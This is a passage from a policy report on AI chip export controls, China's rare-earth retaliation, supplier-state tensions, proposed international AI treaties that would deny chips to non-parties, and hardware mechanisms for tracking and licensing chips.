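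BIS also warns that if a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from its country or lower the country's status in the export control system. This threat gives the government a reason to police companies that no longer care about chips. Malaysia's quick response suggests that such pressure can work on a state that trades heavily with the United States, though Malaysia also had its own reasons to keep smugglers out.

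An AI agreement could not simply copy the rule, because the rule identifies forbidden customers by nationality. An American developer that went to a haven to escape a limit on training would pass every check. An agreement would instead have to restrict what any customer could do with the chips.

That would be easier for cloud providers in one way, because they already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, whereas they have to investigate who owns the customer. A customer would need about 10,600 H100s to reach a cap of 10^26 operations within a year, so providers could leave most small customers alone. They would still have to check identities to catch a developer that split its work among several accounts.

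The rule is weakest against a data center that uses no American chips. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's in Southeast Asia, but a haven might need only a small share of Huawei's output. A tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over six weeks. The data center's owner would have no Nvidia deliveries to lose, so the United States would have to rely on its threats against the host country.

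## Retaliation and resentment: what supplier controls cost diplomatically

Malaysia cooperated with the November 2026 rule partly because it had little leverage over the United States. China has much more. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 91 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made about 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Since 2023, China has used its control of these and other minerals to respond to foreign restrictions.

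| When | American or allied step | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | the Netherlands and Japan restrict chipmaking machines | export licenses for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | the US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, one day later |
| April 2025 | steep US tariffs | export licenses for seven rare earths |
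| May 2025 | the US warns against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world | slower rare-earth exports |
| September 2025 | the US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | worldwide rare-earth rules |
| November 2026 | the US limits rented computing | a protest and a threat to retaliate |

The account of the 2025 sequence comes from a newspaper report that Visit in Rajasthan reposted as *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*. The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls, because it singled out the United States and came the day after the controls. The licensing requirements of April 2025 did the most damage, but they were a response to tariffs rather than chip controls. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Ford closed a Chicago car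 plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets.

### The rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China went much further and, for the first time according to the law firm Jones Day (2025), claimed control over certain goods that foreigners made outside China, much as the United States does with chips. The main text, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covered magnets containing any of several rare earths, parts containing such magnets, and sputtering targets (the blocks of metal from which chip factories deposit thin films on wafers).

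A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export a listed item from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A Dutch company selling a €10,000 positioning motor to a chip factory in Arizona would have to apply to Beijing if the motor's magnet contained €10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with American parts is 25 percent, though the United States has lowered it to zero for some chipmaking machines. A whole lithography machine is so expensive that rare earths would probably make up less than 0.1 percent of its value, but motors and spare parts sold separately might reach the threshold.

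A second test covered listed items made abroad from Chinese rare earths with certain processing technologies, regardless of the rare earths' share of the value. Each seller also had to give the next buyer a declaration of the item's Chinese content, so that the duty to apply for a license would follow the material down the supply chain.

The notice then sorted applications by user and purpose:

- China would in principle refuse foreign military users, blacklisted companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries, and any use that might improve military capabilities.
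- It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometers or smaller, advanced memory chips, the equipment to make either, and AI with potential military uses.
- Exporters of goods for medical emergencies and disaster relief would only have to notify the ministry.

Every leading AI chip falls well inside the 14-nanometer limit, so China could have approved each order or held up the whole industry. For arms makers, the rule was close to an embargo. Fighter aircraft and missiles use samarium-cobalt magnets, which keep working at high temperatures, and few producers outside China could have supplied replacements quickly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the rules resembled American ones in their terms but covered a wide range of commercial goods without reference to any security use.

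The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December and never did, but trade still suffered. Project Blue, a minerals consultancy, found that shipments sat in ports while exporters of magnet materials waited to learn what licenses they needed, and that even some companies with valid permits held their goods back.

### What each side gave up

President Trump responded by threatening a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware. Three weeks after China's announcement, he and President Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea to a truce.

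The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the terms. China would suspend the October rules worldwide, issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium and several other minerals, and buy American soybeans. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States also dropped the 100 percent tariff.

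The most important American concession on export controls was a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. The rule would have stopped these companies from buying through subsidiaries by applying the same restrictions to any company they owned at least half of. BIS regarded this loophole as a security problem and had issued the rule only weeks earlier, but suspended it in return for minerals.

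The United States had begun holding back on export controls before the truce. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough moves against China during the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again was part of the negotiations on rare earths and magnets.

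By February 2026 the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Staff responsible for foreign technology threats were told to concentrate on Iran and Russia instead. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said of China's leverage, "It ties the president's hands." The administration also wanted a successful summit and soybean sales, so the minerals may not explain every delay.

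China gave up less than the White House announced. In October 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls, but the suspension left several older restrictions on rare earths and other minerals in force, as the law firm Pillsbury noted at the time. The White House dropped that phrase after the two presidents met again in May 2026. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets the omission as implicit acceptance of the licensing system.

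### After the first year

The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its own suspension to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

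A week later BIS released its rule on rented computing, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs. But on 24 November China also extended until 27 January a separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) also reports that the ban on sales to American military users stayed in place.

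Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The article also quotes a former Chinese official as saying that China had learned to carry out its promises step by step. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are likely to discuss extending the truce.

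So far, China has used its control of minerals mostly to stop the United States from adding export controls. The core controls remain in place, and Nvidia's best chips are still off limits. Blocking new controls would still be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because its parties would have to tighten their definitions of restricted chips every year or two. If a holdout could shut down the parties' car factories, they would have to negotiate each revision with it.

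China's leverage may also shrink, for the same reason that chip controls weaken. After China held back rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan paid for mines elsewhere and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries take years to build, and Japan's experience suggests that a country can spend a decade on the problem and still depend on China for most of its supply.

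### The contest at the United Nations

China has also taken its case against export controls to the UN General Assembly. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states to drop any that conflicted with their treaty obligations. China has sponsored further versions since, but none are binding because the Assembly can only make recommendations.

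Supporters argued that the nuclear and chemical treaties promise access to technology for peaceful purposes, and that small groups of rich states take this access away under rules that outsiders did not help write. Iran and others had long said the same about the Australia Group. The United States, its allies and most other Western states voted no, arguing that controls make trade possible by giving sellers confidence in their buyers, that suppliers refuse few applications, and that each treaty already has meetings for such complaints.

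A low refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies seldom apply for licenses they expect governments to refuse. But the vote also shows that the resentment was limited. The 78 supporters made up only about 40 percent of the UN's members, although developing countries hold well over half the seats, and many developing countries abstained or did not vote.

The argument from treaty rights does not yet apply to AI chips, because no treaty promises anyone access to them. Including such a promise in an AI agreement would attract developing countries, but it would also give a party that the suppliers distrusted legal grounds for complaint. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote another Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capabilities, which called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. More than 140 states sponsored it.

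China's rare-earth rules make it a less convincing critic of supplier controls. They would have required companies in Brazil or Vietnam, as well as in the United States, to get a permit. In early November 2026, China also proposed export curbs on its AI technology, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

### Strain among the suppliers

Controls on chips also depend on allies who did not all want them. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 rules on chipmaking machines after months of American persuasion. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules left out, citing their American parts, so ASML, a Dutch company, needed American permission to export them. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of those machines but left the restriction much as the United States had set it.

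The toolmakers did not lose sales to the controls at first. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024, as Chinese factories took delivery of old orders and bought ahead of new restrictions. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip tools, also came to earn more than 40 percent of its revenue in China. This made the early controls easier for the Dutch and Japanese governments to accept, but it left both companies with more revenue at risk from further controls.

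Japan faces more direct pressure. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned of economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared for its supply of minerals. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru, on an export watch list and placed others under export controls. It cited Japan's "remilitarization", so the measures may have had little to do with chips, but they show how exposed a supplier state can be.

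South Korea had the least say in the controls. The American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory applied directly to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. Both companies also run large memory factories in China. These factories took many years and billions of dollars to build, and they need American tools. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the companies' standing permission to import those tools, and in December it gave them licenses for 2026 only, so the factories now depend on yearly approval.

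The Affiliates Rule caused trouble in Europe before the United States suspended it. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a Chinese company on the American blacklist, so the rule would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia. It blamed mismanagement and denied acting under American pressure. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short of parts. The United States and China negotiated the resumption of those exports as part of their truce, although the shortage had mainly affected American allies.

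### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States set up a group called Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration, while the Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Netherlands, Germany and Argentina joined in June 2026 (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026)). By that summer the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

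All five states that Belfield considers essential for AI chips therefore take part in some form. But the closer a commitment comes to controlling technology, the fewer of them have made it. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology from illicit transfer and unauthorized access: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands, which supplies the lithography machines, and Taiwan, which supplies the processors, did not sign.

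The Pax Silica declaration creates five working groups and shared definitions of what needs protection. It imposes no trade bans or legal duties, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Australia Group is also non-binding, but it has common control lists and its members consult each other over refused sales. Pax Silica has announced nothing similar. Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is unfocused and centered on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

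Its purpose makes it an awkward basis for an AI agreement. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must "ensure American-led systems are the global default". A coalition formed to win the AI race could coordinate export licenses, but its members have not agreed to limit AI, and a state outside it would have good reason to doubt that its aim was safety. Membership also gives little protection from American controls. On the day Singapore signed the November declaration, BIS released the rule that put new license requirements on chips sent there.

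### Which costs a better design could avoid

Any effective restriction would cause some of this damage. ASML and Nvidia lose sales whenever China cannot buy their products, and China has a reason to retaliate whether one government or twenty cut it off. China introduced its first mineral controls in mid-2023, after three governments had coordinated their policies. Suppliers that cooperate can spread the damage and share stockpiles, but they are unlikely to prevent retaliation.

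Other costs came from the United States acting alone. The dispute over older ASML machines, the yearly licenses for Korean factories and the worst of the Nexperia crisis might not have happened if the suppliers had agreed on the rules beforehand. But reaching agreement would have taken longer, giving Chinese companies more time to stockpile, as they did between the American rules of 2022 and the Dutch rules of 2023.

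The changing aims of American policy did a different kind of harm. When the United States traded the Affiliates Rule for minerals, China learned that retaliation could reverse a security measure, which makes it more likely to retaliate against the next one. Allies also learned that a restriction they had accepted for security might be bargained away in someone else's trade deal.

The November rule adds to the suspicion because it favors American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents it as part of promoting American technology worldwide, and the exemption for American companies makes it harder for their Malaysian competitors to believe the rule is about security.

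An obvious reply is to tie the control to a published safety standard and restore supply to any state that meets it. The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields. After the United States agreed to accept turtle protection comparable to its own, only one of the four countries that had challenged its ban on shrimp imports went back to the WTO. The European Union has run a similar system against illegal fishing since 2010. It warns a country that falls short of published criteria, bans its fish if it does not improve, and lifts the warning or ban once it does. South Korea received a warning in 2013, tightened its fishing law and was cleared in 2015. The EU banned fish from Belize in March 2014 and lifted the ban that December.

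These countries complied, but they may still have felt resentment, and each wanted to sell to a market far larger than its own. The fishing system is less reassuring about powerful states. Through 2025 the EU had never issued a warning to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and smaller countries have complained of a double standard.

A way to regain supply also does little for buyers who cannot rely on it. China's rare-earth system lets any company apply for a license, but foreign manufacturers resent it because officials can slow approvals whenever relations worsen. As a buyer, China restricted imports of the H20 and H200 chips after the United States had cleared them for sale. A standard with fixed deadlines for decisions and inspectors independent of the supplier would reduce that distrust somewhat. China would probably still reject the standard unless it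 also applied to American developers, which no American chip control has done.

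## Proposals for AI agreements that deny chips to non-parties

Three detailed proposals would limit American developers as well as foreign ones, and would refuse AI chips to states that did not accept the limits. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization that would certify countries, and restrictions on AI-related trade with any country it had not certified. Belfield proposed the Secure Chips Agreement in 2024. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

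| Design | Who must agree | What a holdout loses | How it regains supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | large purchases of the most advanced AI chips | an international agency finds that it follows the safeguards |
| Superintelligence treaty (MIRI's draft) | the US and China first, then as many others as possible | AI chips and chipmaking machines; other modern chips need permission | it joins, declares its chips and admits inspectors |
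| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | a few major states to begin with | AI chips and models, and sales of goods made with its AI | the organization certifies its regulation |

### From export controls to a treaty

Belfield models the Secure Chips Agreement on the NPT, with a new International AI Agency in the role of the IAEA. The agency would develop standards for national AI regulation, monitor compliance with them, and help its members share the benefits of AI. Belfield would build the agreement on the existing chip controls in four phases:

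1. Companies give each advanced chip a unique number and report every transfer to a registry. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips must contain security features, such as a way to prove their location or a need for renewed permission.
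4. The parties withhold chips from states outside the agency's safeguards.

The first three phases would also help the United States enforce its existing controls, so governments could begin them without committing to the fourth. Belfield counts this as an advantage because it keeps the option of a fourth phase open. But governments might stop after the third phase, leaving outsiders with a better-enforced embargo and still no way to end it.

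The restriction would be narrow, leaving a holdout its supply of ordinary electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the restricted chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade to show that suppliers could run such a system. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Having fewer manufacturers makes it easier for governments to act together, but it is little evidence of how well an outsider could manage without them. Huawei's weaker chips might be good enough for a state that only wanted to exceed a fixed limit on training, just as the basic centrifuges that Kemp studied were good enough for a bomb.

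Belfield's claim that chips are hard to stockpile fits his own plan better than it would fit a plan with a fixed limit. He expects the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it catches only the largest models. Each year, a non-party would therefore find it harder to train a model above the threshold on old chips.

Belfield lists two drawbacks besides smuggling and other ways around the controls. The agreement would allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others, a common complaint about the NPT, and large buyers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits. It could also antagonize China, though Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain its supply of chips.

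That reply would be more convincing if China had a say in the agency. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese spying. The same paper also proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies train frontier models together. China would then have to open its data centers to an agency run by its competitors.

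In 2024 Belfield also expected the chip controls to continue because both Democrats and Republicans supported them. They have continued, but the United States has since approved sales of H200 chips to China without asking it to limit its AI. That leaves the United States with less to offer China later in return for safeguards.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty has much stricter limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require inspectors to approve runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a declared and monitored site. MIRI's researchers set the limits this low because nobody can predict the scale at which AI becomes dangerous, and they believe that one superintelligent system anywhere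 could kill everyone.

Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, or the factories that make such chips. Because that rule cannot bind non-parties, Article VI is meant to achieve the same result through commitments by the parties. They would presume approval for sales of AI chips to each other and presume denial for sales of chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Sales of the machines would require consent from both the United States and China even when the buyer was a party, in case the buyer later withdrew with a working chip industry.

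The draft would also require parties to get authorization before selling non-parties any non-AI chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. It does not specify how often the treaty's technical body would authorize such sales, or whether a finished phone counts as a chip. If the body often refused, non-parties would lose far more than under Belfield's plan, but the ban would also be harder to defend under trade law.

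A company in a non-party could still rent remote access to AI chips in a party's territory, where inspectors could check that nobody broke the training limits. MIRI's researchers suggest that the parties could ban this too, and even ban outsiders from using AI models online. One argument for allowing rental is that a country that can rent supervised chips has less need of its own, but it also has less reason to join the agreement.

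The draft's commentary lists the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls as precedents for these sales bans. MIRI's researchers add that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work. That caution is justified, because Syria, India and Pakistan all built the weapons that suppliers had tried to keep from them. The list omits the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which has the best record on membership.

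Taiwan would need special treatment. It is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and MIRI's researchers propose a similar arrangement for AI. That arrangement would also have to change how the sales rules apply to Taiwan, because the presumption of denial would otherwise cut TSMC off from the lithography machines it needs to make the coalition's chips.

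If refusing to sell chips failed, Article XII would allow parties to use sabotage, seizure or military strikes against a state that was developing superintelligence or about to do so, whether or not it had joined. These would be last resorts, normally used after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a non-party would have made no such promise and would keep its rights under the UN Charter.

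A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. This would discourage states from joining to get chips and then leaving, but it would also make joining riskier for a government that isn't sure the treaty will last.

### Whether two powers could bring in the rest

MIRI's researchers believe the United States and China, if both were worried enough, could bring other potential AI developers into the treaty or hold back those developers' AI until it posed no threat. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

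The United States and China would have great economic power over a third country. Together they have most of the world's AI computing power, and other countries' factories depend on American chipmaking tools and Chinese rare earths. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would hesitate to cut off the United States, but they would have much less to fear if the United States asked them to cut off another country. Nearly every state would plausibly join, as happened with the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

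But the NPT still left four states with nuclear weapons outside it, and MIRI's standard would not allow even one failure. The low limit on training also makes denial harder. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. The first 35,000 GB300s that the United States licensed for G42 could do it in about 11 hours. States could also buy chips during the negotiations, before the treaty took effect.

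MIRI's researchers chose the limit to leave a margin, so a developer could pass it without building a superintelligence. That margin would shrink if researchers outside the treaty kept finding better methods. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a job that now takes 50,000 H100s would take about 200. The treaty bans the research behind such gains, but only for its parties.

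The United States and China might also protect their partners, as the United States did when it sought a nuclear exemption for India, and as China did when it sold reactors to Pakistan. The draft would make this harder, because either country could veto an exception that the technical body approved for the other's partner. But if China supplied a partner anyway, the United States would have to tolerate it or risk the whole agreement.

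Smaller parties would have little protection against changes to the terms. Only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could adopt amendments. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. India might well refuse to join on such terms, having seen the nuclear suppliers tighten their rules less than three years after exempting it.

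The two powers could probably bring in most states, but MIRI's researchers offer much less support for the claim that the powers could safely contain the rest. Refusing to sell more chips to a state that already had thousands would come too late, and the coalition would have to rely on sanctions or force.

### Goods made with uncertified AI

Trager and colleagues would add an import ban. Their International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate AI to a common standard and enforce their rules, much as a UN agency audits countries' aviation safety. The United States can bar the airlines of countries that fall short of the aviation standards. Similarly, certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips and models.

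According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by GovAI, where some of the report's authors worked, a few major states could start the scheme. They could also make both trade bans a condition of certification, so each country would have to write the bans into its own law. Punishing an outsider would then no longer require a new political decision each time, which partly solves the credibility problem in Barrett's model. However, if one large market left, others might drop the bans too.

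The banned goods would be hard to identify, because the import ban would extend to "any AI involved in product development". A car part may carry no trace of the model that helped design it. The same was true of the goods made with CFCs that the Montreal Protocol's parties decided not to ban.

Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing two methods from other fields: the records timber companies keep of each step from forest to shop, and digital marks that record where a file came from. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. But sawmills can store certified logs separately, whereas a customs officer would find no trace of a chatbot's help in an engineer's design. Honest companies could label their files, but a missing label would not prove anything about a file's origin. Published models would be even harder to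 trace, because anyone in a certified country could download one, adjust it and rename it.

A narrower ban on AI services could work better. When a company pays for access to a model, the contract names the seller, so a government could forbid purchases from sellers in uncertified countries. This would hurt a small country that hoped to rely on AI exports. It would put less pressure on the United States, because members would lose access to leading models and might suffer more than the United States would.

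Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that outside assessment changes behavior. The task force grades countries on their rules against money laundering and publicly lists those with weak rules. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but Trager and colleagues note that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen. The figures therefore suggest that certification can get countries to adopt rules, which is useful but less than an AI agreement would need.

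The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could still train a dangerous model in a military or intelligence program. Certification would probably not guarantee chips either, because suppliers could keep refusing sales for other reasons. An honest state could then accept every standard and still be denied chips. Iran and others made a similar complaint about the Australia Group.

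For small countries, the organization could monitor AI companies on the government's behalf. This would help states that are willing to take part but have too few officials, a shortage that probably delayed many small countries in joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Tracking chips and switching them off

All three plans depend on knowing where the chips are. They would also work better if suppliers could stop chips they had already delivered. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 such measures in April 2026, including these:

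| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centers | usable now |
| Registry of chips | needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location check by software | needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location check built into the chip to resist tampering | needs research and development |
| Chips that stop without renewed permission | needs research and development |
| Several governments must approve each training run | speculative |

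A chip registry works like a vehicle register. It can show, for example, that 5,000 chips went to a company in Malaysia, but if the company sells them secretly, the entry stays the same until somebody checks. Because only a small number of factories make the chips, it would be easier to record every new one from the start.

A location check can reveal that a chip has moved by timing its reply to a coded question from a trusted server. If a chip that should be in Frankfurt is in Shanghai, almost 9,000 kilometers away, a signal from a server in Frankfurt needs at least about 59 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light. That delay is thousands of times longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, and much easier to detect.

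Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough to verify chips' locations and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, for example by letting another device near the server answer. An owner could also disconnect the chip, so the check needs a penalty for failing to reply, such as making the chip stop working when nobody can verify its location.

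The most detailed design for chips that need renewed permission to keep working, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. A new license from the authority tops up the allowance, and if it runs out, the circuit blocks an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another version, a chip without a valid license would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

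With such hardware, the United States could respond to a broken promise in Abu Dhabi by letting the licenses expire. But chip designers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the hardware would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. MIRI's researchers think technicians could refit existing chips within one or two years if the coalition already knew where the chips were, but a non-party could refuse to let the technicians in.

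Many governments would also refuse to buy computers that a foreign power could switch off. Ansari therefore considers remote shutdown politically speculative, though engineers could probably build it. Several governments could share control so that none could cut off a buyer alone, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Until someone does, remote shutdown would give buyers a reason to prefer Huawei.

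Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors could see that someone had tampered with it, as with the IAEA's seals. This is a sensible standard for a state that has accepted inspections in return for chips. It would not help with smuggled chips in a non-party, where no inspector would see the broken seal. The hardware there would have to resist tampering by a government's laboratories.

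Another approach is to slow the connections between chips so that nobody can combine them into a large cluster. Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button" with chip registries, licenses and built-in limits on computation, doubt that this will work for long. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on chips spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the technique is improving quickly.

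*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other verification methods need years of work. It also notes that export controls can help even if they persuade no one to join an agreement, because keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to admit inspectors.

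### The declarations of 2026

The AI declarations that governments are now discussing are much weaker than any of the three plans. Six countries and ten companies, but not the United States or China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The call sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so a ban on trade with non-signatories would have no shared limits to protect.

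Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include trade with countries that stay out, but governments have not yet negotiated the text.
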